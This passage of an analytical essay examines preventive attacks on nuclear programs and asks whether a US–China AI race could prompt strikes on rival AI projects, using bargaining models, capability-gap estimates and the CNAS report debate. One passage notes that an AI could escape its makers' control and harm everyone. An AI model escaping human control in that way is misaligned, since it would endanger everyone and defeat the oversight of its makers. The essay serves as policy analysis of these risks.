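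Fuhrmann and Kreps found no sign that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. Individual decisions seem to contradict this. India held back from Kahuta partly because it feared condemnation, Bush gave a similar reason for refusing Olmert, and President Johnson refused to start a war with China. Perhaps fear of the consequences often stops a government only after it has begun planning an attack. If planning and attacking both count as positive cases, that kind of restraint will be hard to detect statistically.

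A companion study, *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann 2011), examined whether 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 worked, counting only state-sanctioned force intended to delay a bomb. The peacetime attacks caused modest delays. Wartime attacks were less effective, because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important targets were. In 1991, for example, American bombers left some Iraqi nuclear facilities untouched because nobody in Washington knew they existed.

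Kreps and Fuhrmann also found that the attacks that gained time came well before the target was close to a bomb. Such early attacks are the hardest to justify legally, because no threat is imminent, and they rest on the weakest evidence, as the estimates of Osirak's plutonium show. In Bas and Coe's model, a government waits until the weapon seems near, but judging by the historical record, the target may by then have too many sites to destroy.

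### The selection problem

Attackers strike when they expect to succeed and to get away with it, so the recorded attacks are mostly on favorable targets. Suppose ten countries have nuclear programs. A single raid would have a 75% chance of causing a long delay in four of them and a 20% chance in the other six. If attackers strike only the first four, a historian will see a success rate of about 75%, although the average chance across all ten is 42%.

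Iraq and Syria were favorable targets. Each had one main facility, neither was about to build a bomb, and neither had a powerful ally willing to fight for it. This fits Schub's finding that preventive conflict is more likely when the declining state starts with a larger advantage. He adds that transitions in which a rising state catches up with its rival are not especially dangerous.

Some of the most important nuclear programs were never attacked. In 1994 the US government was prepared to risk a war to stop North Korea's program, according to Defense Secretary William Perry, but it settled for a diplomatic agreement. General Gary Luck predicted that a raid like the one on Osirak would lead North Korea to invade the South. The agreement later collapsed, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Fear of retaliation helped protect the program, but a list of attacks leaves this case out.

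Attacks on countries that already have the bomb are rarer still. Americans in the 1950s and Soviet leaders in 1969 considered them but did not carry them out. The only clear case is Iraq's missile attack on Dimona during the 1991 Gulf War, which missed by a wide margin. The 2010 study covers only targets without nuclear weapons, so its finding about retaliation cannot show that governments would ignore the risk of a nuclear response.

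Selection bias can also make attacks look less effective than they are. If governments mostly attack the rivals most determined to get a bomb, those rivals are also the most likely to try again, and historians may blame the attack for determination that preceded it. This is a fair objection to the harshest assessments of the Osirak strike. But it doesn't justify expecting similar results against a stronger target, because a determined country with more resources would recover faster than Iraq did.

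### What made the difference

| | Iraq, 1981 | Syria, 2007 | Iran, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key sites | One reactor | One reactor | Several, some underground |
| Ability to replace what was lost | France declined to rebuild; Iraq turned to uranium | Depended on North Korea | Makes its own centrifuges |
| Main gap in knowledge afterwards | The new secret program | Whether other sites existed | Where the uranium is |
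| Retaliation at the time | None | None | Missile attacks and disruption of oil shipping |

An attacker gains most by destroying something that the whole program needs and the target can't easily replace. In the Second World War, the Allies repeatedly attacked a Norwegian plant because it was Germany's source of heavy water, which German scientists wanted for a reactor. Bombing in November 1943 set production back by only a few months, and saboteurs had to sink the ferry carrying the remaining stock in 1944. Iran's program was spread across more sites. Years before the first strikes on it, Fuhrmann listed six facilities that an attacker would probably have to destroy.

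Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's nuclear program is. A country just starting out may decide that a bomb is no longer worth pursuing, as Syria apparently did. One that is partway to a bomb, as Iraq was, may either give up or try harder. A country that has mastered every step of making a bomb can rebuild more quickly, and the attack gives it a stronger reason to want a deterrent. She warned in 2011 that an attack on Iran might therefore hasten an Iranian bomb. There was no visible sign of this by November 2026, although inspectors were unable to verify it.

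An attacker needs good intelligence about where everything is, but an attack can end the inspections that best provide it. Iraq moved its work out of inspectors' sight after the 1981 attack, and Iran shut inspectors out after it was attacked in 2025. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said in November 2026 that the IAEA probably wanted to visit the damaged plants to assess how well American weapons had worked. Iran has refused access until the war ends permanently and the United States meets Iran's conditions. A second attack may therefore have to rely on poorer information than the first.

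Israel could treat its raids of 1981 and 2007 as single operations because neither Iraq nor Syria retaliated. Israel had not taken this for granted. *The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli security institute INSS, lists missile fire and all-out war among the risks of such an attack. Iran did retaliate in 2026, striking commercial data centers as well as military targets. It also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the world's oil, as Fuhrmann had warned it might. In November 2026 Iran was still demanding an end to sanctions and the release of its frozen money in return for reopening the strait.

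## Would an AI lead shift power enough to justify an attack?

The strikes on Iran achieved an uncertain delay, and a wider war followed within a year. A government would run that kind of risk over a rival's AI only if it expected the AI to greatly affect who would win a later war. Whether it would depends partly on how fast an AI lead can grow and partly on what AI can do against an enemy with nuclear weapons.

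### How a gap grows

Suppose two countries each double the capability of their best AI every four months, and country B trails country A by four months. A is then always one doubling ahead, so its AI stays twice as capable as B's for as long as both keep up that pace, however much both improve.

Now suppose A's AI starts to speed up A's research, so that A's doubling time falls to two months while B's stays at four. Over the next year, A doubles six times and B three times.

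| Months after A speeds up | A's capability | B's capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 32 | 4 | 8 |
| 12 | 128 | 8 | 16 |

The gap has grown from twofold to sixteenfold, though it looks much less alarming when measured in months. At the end of the year, B has the capability that A had in month 4, so B is eight months behind, compared with four at the start. But at its own pace, B would need another sixteen months to reach A's current level. Published estimates usually give how long ago the leader had the follower's current capability, which understates the time needed to catch up if the follower is progressing more slowly.

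The sixteenfold gap also depends on B staying slow for the whole year. If B copies A's methods after six months and then also doubles every two months, the ratio stops growing at about 5.7. Rendall and colleagues note that, for this reason, some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

### How far behind is China?

Most test-based estimates put China's best models several months behind America's. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the lag at three to six months as of late November 2026 and warns that it could grow to nine. Chinese companies face American export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. So far, America's very large lead in computing power has produced only a modest lead in models. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American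 chips*, the United States has roughly sixteen times as much computing power for AI, yet Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier.

Government testers have reached similar conclusions. In the spring, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the American frontier, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. CAISI (2026) later found that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, also lagged behind the frontier, though it was probably the best downloadable model when it was released. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that downloadable models lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

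Other measures suggest near parity. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat two of the best American models in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding, which means building the part of a website or program that users see. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared that the race had been reset overnight. CAISI then published a preliminary comparison of American and Chinese models' hacking skills. The trend for Chinese models still trailed, but Kimi K3's score was based on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

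Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the top US and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Six months later, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% and called that the lowest on record, which can't be right if both used the same scale. A 3% gap in scores and a six-month lead may well describe the same models, since two models can score nearly the same on a test that is easy for both.

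The estimates for the past two years don't resemble the table above. Most fall between four and ten months, and they show no clear widening. But they leave out unreleased models, and a company whose AI was rapidly improving its own successors might not release the results.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI appears to be doing more of the laboratories' research, judging by their own figures. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several of these. Anthropic's staff estimated that one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. The code added per Anthropic engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. When Anthropic compared the model's research decisions with its human researchers' decisions, the model did better 64% of the time. OpenAI reported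 in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

These companies have an interest in looking impressive, and most of the figures measure activity or opinion. More code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high.

They then ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if a company stopped adding researchers and chips. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. In their model it requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

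- how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows, which they put at about 1
- how much research effort grows when AI gets more capable, which nobody has measured well
- how much more capable AI gets when algorithms improve, which they put at about 6.5

Each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures AI capability by combining results from many benchmarks, would therefore have to raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. This effect has not been measured.

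Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. If Anthropic's researchers did become four times as productive over those 16 points, their productivity rose about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, it would have had to rise more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining now, but that it seems to be getting stronger and could become self-sustaining soon.

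This calculation is rough and lacks one crucial number. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, so the most recent gains may be larger. A lead can also widen without a self-sustaining loop. If AI makes A's researchers twice as productive before it does the same for B's, A pulls ahead for a while, even if the effect later fades for lack of chips.

Cunningham and colleagues expect any acceleration to begin in tasks whose results are easy to check, such as software and mathematics. Hacking is similar, since an attempt to break into a test system either works or fails. Supplying an army or beating a live enemy gives much slower and less certain feedback. An AI lead could therefore become dangerous in cyberspace well before it matters much elsewhere.

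### From better AI to a stronger military

An AI that scores sixteen times higher on some index doesn't make an army sixteen times stronger. James Fearon explains why in a chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues. He supposes that AGI comes up with a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work. Engineers still have to turn the idea into a machine, and somebody has to build factories and find suppliers. Then the armed forces have to buy the drones, train people to use them and change their plans, which takes thousands of small decisions by officials who disagree with one another.

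If a new drone takes one year to engineer, two to mass-produce and one to bring into service, then at the end of A's year of rapid AI progress, all the drones in its units would still be designs from before that year. Better AI might shorten each stage, but Fearon thinks the slowest parts are political and organizational. In his view, the biggest military gains may go to the country that uses AI to make its arms industry far more efficient, and that depends more on its government and society than on its AI.

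Such delays don't necessarily remove the temptation to attack. If the sudden loss of strength in the earlier example were three periods away, the declining state would gain by waiting. But in the last period before the loss, it would face the same choice as in that example and would attack, much as governments do in Bas and Coe's model.

Besides delaying the shift, however, production and training spread it out, because drones leave a factory in batches and units train one after another. In the example, peace held when the declining state lost power in three steps and could get good terms early on.

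Cyber weapons avoid most of these delays because a country can use new software almost immediately. Fearon accepts that a state could gain a great deal, at least for a time, if its AI could find every intrusion in its own networks and disable the enemy's communications, but he doesn't know whether this is realistic. He suspects that such tools would slightly favor peace if both sides had them, because no commander could be sure that a complicated attack would work when the enemy might already be inside the attacker's computers.

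### The case for a decisive shift

In his chapter, Karl Mueller lists what enthusiasts think AGI could give a country: attacks that nobody else can defend against, protection from a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and the ability to manipulate a rival's political system. Any one of these would shift power substantially. A country with the first two would no longer need to fear nuclear retaliation.

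Rendall and colleagues describe how an AI lead might shift power. AI that improves its own successors could move from human level to superintelligence very quickly, and because software is easy to copy, its owner could run it in enormous numbers. Some analysts fear that it could then find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design a missile defense that stops every missile. Others worry about new biological weapons. AI might also improve chips and the factories that make them, which would reduce some of the delays that Fearon's argument relies on.

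Cunningham and colleagues, who are generally cautious, also think that rapid self-improvement could turn a small lead in technical skill into a large gap in power. If one year of research produced ten years' worth of progress, a rival six months behind could face weapons it didn't know how to counter. This is the best argument for taking a decisive shift seriously. It doesn't depend on predicting which weapon would cause the shift, but that also makes it hard to test.

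### Fearon's reply

Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to undo the main effect of nuclear weapons, which is that a country can lose its cities to an enemy it has already beaten on the battlefield. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet no great power can safely invade it. Fearon thinks that even a huge AI-driven advantage in wealth and conventional arms would not let a country conquer a well-prepared nuclear rival. AGI would change that only if it made possible a nearly perfect defense or a reliable disarming strike, which destroys all the enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can use them.

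A disarming strike has to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks of weapons at almost the same time. If an attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each of a hundred targets, it has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. AI might improve these odds, but Fearon's deeper objection is that nobody could know them. The operation would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and no country can rehearse it against the real enemy. The defender can also add cheap decoys. Edward Geist, whose work Fearon draws on, argues that combining data from all the necessary sensors may be impossible for any computer.

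Hacking the enemy's command systems wouldn't solve the problem for long. The defender could isolate them further from outside networks and use printed codes. Even if the hack worked, the attacker would have to destroy the weapons before communications came back.

Fearon thinks a perfect missile defense is even less likely, because missiles can change course at random and a computer can't predict a random choice. If a defense did stop every missile, a rival could smuggle small nuclear devices into the defended country or send them into its ports on underwater drones. Fearon also passes on a colleague's suggestion that if AI could find any submarine at sea, the United States, Russia and China could keep theirs in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

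He accepts that an AI with highly effective mind control could defeat all of this, but he argues that no useful policy discussion is possible if people may assume AGI has any power the laws of physics allow.

Fearon's argument is strong against the claim that a country could safely use AI to disarm a great power, but weaker against the possibility of smaller shifts in power. He expects nuclear powers to remain willing to fight or make threats over territory that matters less to them than survival, and he says that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. His argument also gives countries without nuclear weapons little reason to feel safe.

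Countermeasures also take time to build. A country with few submarines or poorly hidden missiles might be vulnerable for several years while it adapted. Fearon doubts that a rival would deliberately attack during that period. He thinks the greater danger is a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. He also admits that the weapons and postures needed to restore deterrence would create new dangers.

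Rendall and colleagues raise the more basic objection that if superintelligence is as far beyond people as its name implies, people may be no better at predicting its weapons than gorillas are at predicting ours. They are right that something can be hard to imagine and still be likely, but their argument gives a government no way to judge how likely a decisive shift is, and the case for attacking depends on that judgment.

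### What leaders believe

Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not it is true. A government that thought its rival was about to gain the ability to launch a disarming strike might attack, even if Fearon was right that no such strike was possible. Mueller thinks beliefs matter more for stability than how soon AGI actually arrives.

There is some evidence that beliefs about the race have diverged from the measurements. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian observes that Americans keep describing China as catching up or winning even though tests consistently show it months behind. On a visit to Washington, Qian asked how large a lead the United States would need to feel safe slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian's explanation is that people who fear losing seize on evidence that confirms the fear and treat Chinese plans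 as achievements. Conversations in one city prove little about what a president would do, but they suggest that better benchmarks wouldn't necessarily calm a frightened government.

Chinese leaders may worry less about AGI. Kyle Chan told a committee of the House of Representatives that their goal is to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, government and other sectors rather than to reach AGI. If so, an American lead in AGI would look less like a threat to China's survival. Their priorities could change quickly, though, and a published industrial plan doesn't show what a government privately fears.

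In their October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would start a preventive war under present conditions. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so most policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not stop the rival's program, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war with another over what looks like harmless research.

But they don't rule it out. They note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a state might do so again if its rival were about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because nobody could photograph an AI improving itself the way American spy planes photographed the missiles in 1962.

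The paper's title refers to three dangers of an AI race: being overtaken, starting a war, and losing control of AI. Loss of control complicates the usual argument for preventive war. A government might want to stop a rival's project even if it trusted the rival completely, because the AI could escape its makers' control and harm everyone. The rival's promise to use the technology gently would not remove that danger. But a government that believed this would have the same reason to fear its own project, and so less reason to attack to win the race.

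### How nuclear weapons change the example

In the earlier example, one unit of benefits per period was worth 10 in total, and each side lost 1 by going to war. With those values, a sudden drop in the declining state's chance of winning, from 0.6 to 0.3, was enough to make it attack.

Suppose nuclear weapons raise the damage from war to 4 for each side. Attacking is now worth 0.6 × 10 − 4 = 2 to the declining state. After the drop, the rising state could get only 0.7 × 10 − 4 = 3 by fighting, so it can credibly promise to leave 7 for its rival. Peace is then worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3 to the declining state, which has no reason to attack even though it loses as much military strength as before.

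Now suppose that AI will let the rising state win a war with certainty and without losses. It could take all 10 units by fighting, so nobody would believe a promise to leave anything for its rival. The declining state can then get only 1 unit from peace, all of it in this period, but 2 from war, so it attacks.

Leaders would probably not know in advance which of these futures was coming. Let p be their confidence that the rival will be able to win for free, and suppose that otherwise their own chance of winning falls to 0.3. If they find out only after the shift, peace is worth:

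p × 1 + (1 − p) × 7.3 = 7.3 − 6.3p

Peace is worth less than 2, the value of attacking, when p is above 5.3/6.3, so the declining state attacks if it is more than about 84% confident that the rival is about to gain a free victory. If war instead costs each side 6, attacking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 6 = 0. Peace is worth at least 1, so the declining state doesn't attack even if it is certain that the rival is about to gain that victory.

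| Cost of war to each side | Value of attacking | Peace if the chance of winning falls to 0.3 | Confidence in a free victory needed to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4.6 | None, it attacks anyway |
| 2 | 4 | 5.5 | 33% |
| 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 63% |
| 4 | 2 | 7.3 | 84% |
| 6 | 0 | 9.1 | It never attacks |

The 84% comes from invented numbers, so it doesn't estimate how sure Washington or Beijing would have to be. But when war is nearly ruinous, a government can justify attacking only if it is almost sure that something extraordinary is about to happen. The lead is a matter of months and the feedback loop is probably not self-sustaining, so present evidence about AI could hardly justify that much confidence, though a government could still reach it by mistake.

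A preventive attack also makes sense only if the rising state could later win with very little loss to itself. Suppose the rising state would win for certain but expected to lose k to retaliation from surviving submarines. It could then get 10 − k by fighting, and peace would be worth 1 + 0.9k to the declining state. War today is still worth 2 to the declining state, so it stays at peace as long as k is more than about 1.1, roughly a quarter of the original 4. A second-strike force can therefore prevent a preventive war even if AI makes most of it useless. This strengthens Fearon's argument, since he only has to show that AGI couldn't remove the last part of the risk.

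Two assumptions may make war look less likely in the example than it is in the world. The rising state gives up the whole unit this period, which real governments rarely do. If it gave up only 60%, the 84% threshold would fall to about 78%. Complete defeat is also worth zero in the example. Leaders who expected the winner to destroy their country would value defeat well below zero, and might then attack even when war cost 6.

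Other assumptions make war more likely. One is that the leaders can't learn more before they have to choose. A government with good spies might be able to wait and see what the rival's AI could do. Another is that any attack is a full war that settles everything. Hitting a few data centers might bring much smaller losses, though it would probably gain much less too.

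## Would the leading or the trailing state attack?

In an AI race, either country could be the declining state. A trailing state might attack because its rival is about to build AGI, and a state that already has AGI might attack because its rival is about to build it too. In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge that war is unlikely, but more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

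*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* bases its finding on a framework from research on preventive war, applied to three hypothetical scenarios. It doesn't assess whether AGI is coming, only what would follow politically if rapid progress continued. The finding in the paper's first version compares preventive wars, while the finding in this later version compares preventive attacks. The later comparison could hold even if the attacks stayed well short of war.

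### What would tempt each side

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the four variables in the framework:

- what kind of shift in power leaders expect
- how well the various ways of stopping it would work
- how much those would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as a war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger

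Burdette and Demelash find that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for the first state to develop it. Leaders must also think they can use force without setting off a general war that would ruin them anyway. A government would have to believe nearly all of this at once, which helps explain why Burdette and Demelash think war is unlikely.

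The same variables may explain why a state with a monopoly on AGI might be more willing to attack. A trailing state has to decide before AGI exists, when nobody knows what it can do, and has to attack a rival that is already ahead. A monopolist has seen what AGI can do and could use it to plan the attack, find hidden facilities and defend itself afterwards. But the monopolist also has less at stake, because it loses an advantage if its rival catches up, while a trailing state may fear for its independence.

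*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the case for an attack by the trailing state into separate claims. One is that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. Another is that China would then act against the American program. A government could believe the first claim and still not act, because it saw no attack that would work or feared the response.

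Katzke (2025) uses similar reasoning against people who want the United States to race. They assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. If both assumptions are true, a rival has a strong reason to attack whichever state is about to get superintelligence. A government can't consistently claim that winning the race would give it decisive power over its rival and that the rival would let it win. Katzke calls the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same.

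### A test with numbers

The earlier bargaining example can show what the finding depends on. As before, the total at stake is 10, each state values the next period at 0.9 of this one, and the rising state gives up everything it can in the current period. Suppose the leader has a 60% chance of winning a war today. AGI raises this to 90% while only the leader has it, and it returns to 60% once both states have AGI. Each side loses 2 in an ordinary war, but a state with a monopoly on AGI loses only 0.5.

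If the trailing state attacks before the leader has AGI, it gets 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2. If it waits and the monopoly lasts, the leader could later get 0.9 × 10 − 0.5 = 8.5 by fighting, so peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 8.5) = 2.35 to the trailing state. This is slightly more than the 2 it would get by attacking, so it stays at peace.

Now suppose the leader has its monopoly and the other state is about to catch up. Attacking is worth 8.5 to the leader. After catching up, the other state could get 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2 by fighting, so peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 2) = 8.2 to the leader. Because this is less than 8.5, the leader attacks.

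| | Trailing state, to prevent a monopoly | Leader, to preserve its monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning now | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Chance of winning after the shift | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Own loss from a war now | 2 | 0.5 |
| Value of attacking | 2 | 8.5 |
| Most that peace can be worth | 2.35 | 8.2 |
| Does it attack? | No | Yes |

Both states face the same drop of 30 percentage points, but only the leader attacks. This result agrees with Burdette and Demelash, but it depends on AGI keeping its owner's losses in war low. If surviving nuclear forces would still inflict a loss of 2 on the monopolist, attacking would be worth only 7 to it, less than the 8.2 from peace. The trailing state would also have less reason to attack, because peace would then be worth up to 3.7 to it. If Fearon is right that AGI can't remove the threat of nuclear retaliation, attacking looks unattractive for both states.

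The two dangers are also connected, which a simple comparison of their probabilities misses. The trailing state's 2.35 holds only if the leader leaves it alone, but the table shows that a monopolist will attack if it expects the other state to catch up. A trailing state that foresees this expects to get 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1 from the next period on, so waiting is worth only 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0.1. Attacking now is worth 2, so it attacks first. The leader's willingness to fight for its monopoly can therefore cause a war to prevent that monopoly. The trailing state could avoid this by giving up AGI, but only if it could convince the leader that it had.

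Beliefs about how long a monopoly will last also affect the two states differently. If both expect it to last for decades, the trailing state has more to fear, but the leader has no need to fight for it. If both expect it to end within a year, the leader may be tempted to use its advantage before then. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn that expecting an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage drives an all-out race. Expecting an overwhelming but short advantage could be just as dangerous once one state has it.

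### The United States and China in the two theories

Copeland expects a dominant state in decline to attack, while Organski and Kugler expect a dissatisfied challenger to attack as it catches up. Both theories are about overall power rather than AI. If the United States is the dominant state and China the challenger, the predicted attacker depends on whether the AI gap is widening or narrowing.

| | Copeland | Organski and Kugler |
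|---|---|---|
| The American AI lead compounds | China is declining and has a motive to attack, but it may be too weak | War becomes less likely, because China falls further from parity |
| China catches up or moves ahead | The United States may attack while it is still stronger | China may attack as it reaches parity |

The theories disagree most about a growing American lead. Organski and Kugler's theory implies that it would make peace more secure. In Copeland's theory, it gives China the fear that leads to war. China isn't the strongest state, but in his account weakness is less of an obstacle to attacking when there are only two great powers.

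If China catches up, one theory predicts a danger of attack by a rising China, and the other by a declining America. American and Chinese officials who fear an attack by the other side could therefore each cite a respectable theory. If both sides acted on these theories, they would confirm each other's fears.

The evidence about AI could support seeing either the United States or China as the state that fears decline. In January 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, judged that the United States led in the performance of the best models but that China was better organized to pursue AGI in terms of national ambition, adoption and infrastructure (SCSP 2025). On that view the United States resembles the Germany of 1914, strong today but worried about its rival's potential. If computing power matters most, the comparison is reversed, because the United States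 has far more of it. Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent but are held back by a shortage of compute, and it expects AI progress to accelerate greatly as compute expands. Anthropic is not neutral, since it competes with these laboratories and accuses them of copying American models, but a Chinese official who believed its argument would have reason to expect China to decline.

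Like any rising state, a government that is confident its AI lead will compound has good reason to wait. The United States would therefore have a motive for a preventive attack only if it expected its lead to shrink or feared that a Chinese breakthrough would suddenly reverse it.

China's chip shortage complicates this further because American policy is partly responsible for it. The Biden administration imposed wide export controls on advanced chips in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts. In September 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of seeking "technological hegemony and computing power monopoly", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry was responding to American accusations about distillation and was not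 threatening force, but its complaint is the kind one would expect from Organski's dissatisfied challenger.

The export controls on compute also resemble the trade restrictions that Copeland blames for Japan's attack in 1941, but only loosely. Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the frontier despite the controls, and *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes an industry that is adapting to its shortage of compute. If China can adapt, it has less reason to risk a war.

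Neither theory accounts for whether the attacker expects a quick victory, which Lee's *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* treats as decisive. Either state could see a few strikes on data centers as a way to win quickly, whether or not they would work.

### What China seems to believe

Clark thinks that future conflict over AI depends largely on whether national leaders believe AGI will transform the world. If Clark is right, the government that believes this more strongly is more likely to attack, and at present that seems to be the American government.

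*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, contains the fullest recent discussion of Chinese views. It offers four interpretations of China's approach and concludes that the truth is a messy mix of them all. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but the Chinese AI community isn't guided by it as Silicon Valley is, and perhaps never will be. This fits Kyle Chan's testimony that China mainly wants to spread AI through its economy.

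*Red Kraken*, from another Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives a more alarming account. It says China has declared its intention to dominate the United States in the AI race. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a government could want to lead the world in useful AI without expecting to build AGI or being willing to risk a war over it.

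A country that follows closely and deploys AI widely has less to fear from coming second. It lets others pay for the first breakthrough, copies what it can and profits from using the result. This strategy would make a Chinese attack less likely, but it works only if there is something to copy. If American companies kept their best models to themselves and stopped distillation, China might no longer be able to follow. Its leaders might then worry more about AGI, even if they had never planned to build it first.

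Chinese officials also have reasons to regard American AI companies as part of American power. In early March 2026, news outlets reported that the Pentagon was discussing partnerships with leading AI companies to automatically search China's power grids and other sensitive networks for weaknesses it could exploit in a conflict. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called the United States the leading source of instability in cyberspace (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026). China Daily (2026) reported that China had expressed "solemn concerns" to Washington and promised to take all necessary measures to protect its networks.

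The episode is consistent with how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, but China was responding to one reported plan, so it doesn't prove that China sees every AI company as an arm of the state. American companies encourage that view when they describe their work as part of a contest with the Chinese Communist Party, as Anthropic has done. If Beijing holds it, private ownership of American AI does little to reassure it, and it may treat a company's breakthrough as a shift in military power before any soldier has used the technology.

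### The CNAS report and Stokes's remarks

Jacob Stokes, the CNAS report's lead author, drew wide attention in September 2026 with his call to prepare for strikes on Chinese data centers. Press accounts have mixed up what the report proposes, what he said at an event a week later, and quotations of unclear origin.

The report, which CNAS published on 27 August, assumes a world where AGI is imminent or already exists and describes its method as "informed speculation". Its executive summary doesn't mention bombing. The closest recommendation is that the United States hold a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The summary also recommends tracking the inputs to AGI, opening diplomatic channels about it with allies and China, and preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

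The report also contains some of the best arguments against an attack. It says AGI wouldn't automatically make its owner dominant, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth and power, which might sometimes fail. The report divides the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, one has it, and both have it. But it says these phases may blur together if nobody can see when AGI arrives, which would make an attack hard to time.

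At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that agencies including the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. This proposal goes further than recommending an exercise because it asks the agencies to start preparing to make a decision, but it does not call for an attack.

The most widely repeated lines are harder to trace to a source. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* attributes to the report a passage that calls "kinetic attacks" the final and most dangerous option. Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* combines the report, the event and a line from Futurism about bombing data centers with conventional munitions. Hotznplotzn, a commenter on an online forum, looked for the munitions line in the report and couldn't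 find it. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but the quoted passages also explain terms like "kinetic attacks", as a writer would for a general audience, so they may come from a popular article that Stokes wrote separately.

OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, drops most of the distinctions. It describes the CNAS report as "suggesting military strikes" and doesn't mention exercises or intelligence requirements.

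Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, called the report highly inflammatory and said that talk of using force against civilian infrastructure was indistinguishable from terrorism. It thought the ideas could become official policy because people move easily between institutes like CNAS and the government, and it stressed that Kurt Campbell, later a senior White House official on Asia, co-founded CNAS. It said that China would not let "this fantasy" succeed, but it threatened no particular response and called for more international cooperation on AI.

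Global Times treated Stokes's phrase about working "backwards from the science to the policy implications" as an admission that he had wanted to influence policy from the start. But he was comparing AI with nuclear weapons, which earlier officials had to understand before they could decide what to do about them. The newspaper had a stronger argument that the report might influence policy. Foreign governments can't easily tell which think tank proposals their rival will adopt, and a Chinese planner would be careless to ignore one from a former White House official.

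The Chinese government is not known to have responded officially to the report. A Global Times article suggests what Beijing is willing to see in print, but it doesn't commit China to anything. The newspaper called the proposed attack "preemptive", though it would be preventive.

### What exercises can add

The scenario exercise in the CNAS report would resemble some that RAND already runs. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025) reports on exercises that used a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants play the Principals Committee, the group of senior officials who advise the president on national security, and a simulated national security adviser leads the discussion. Each scenario presents an acute crisis that is also a sign of progress toward transformative AI. The participants work out what the crisis means and recommend how the US government should respond.

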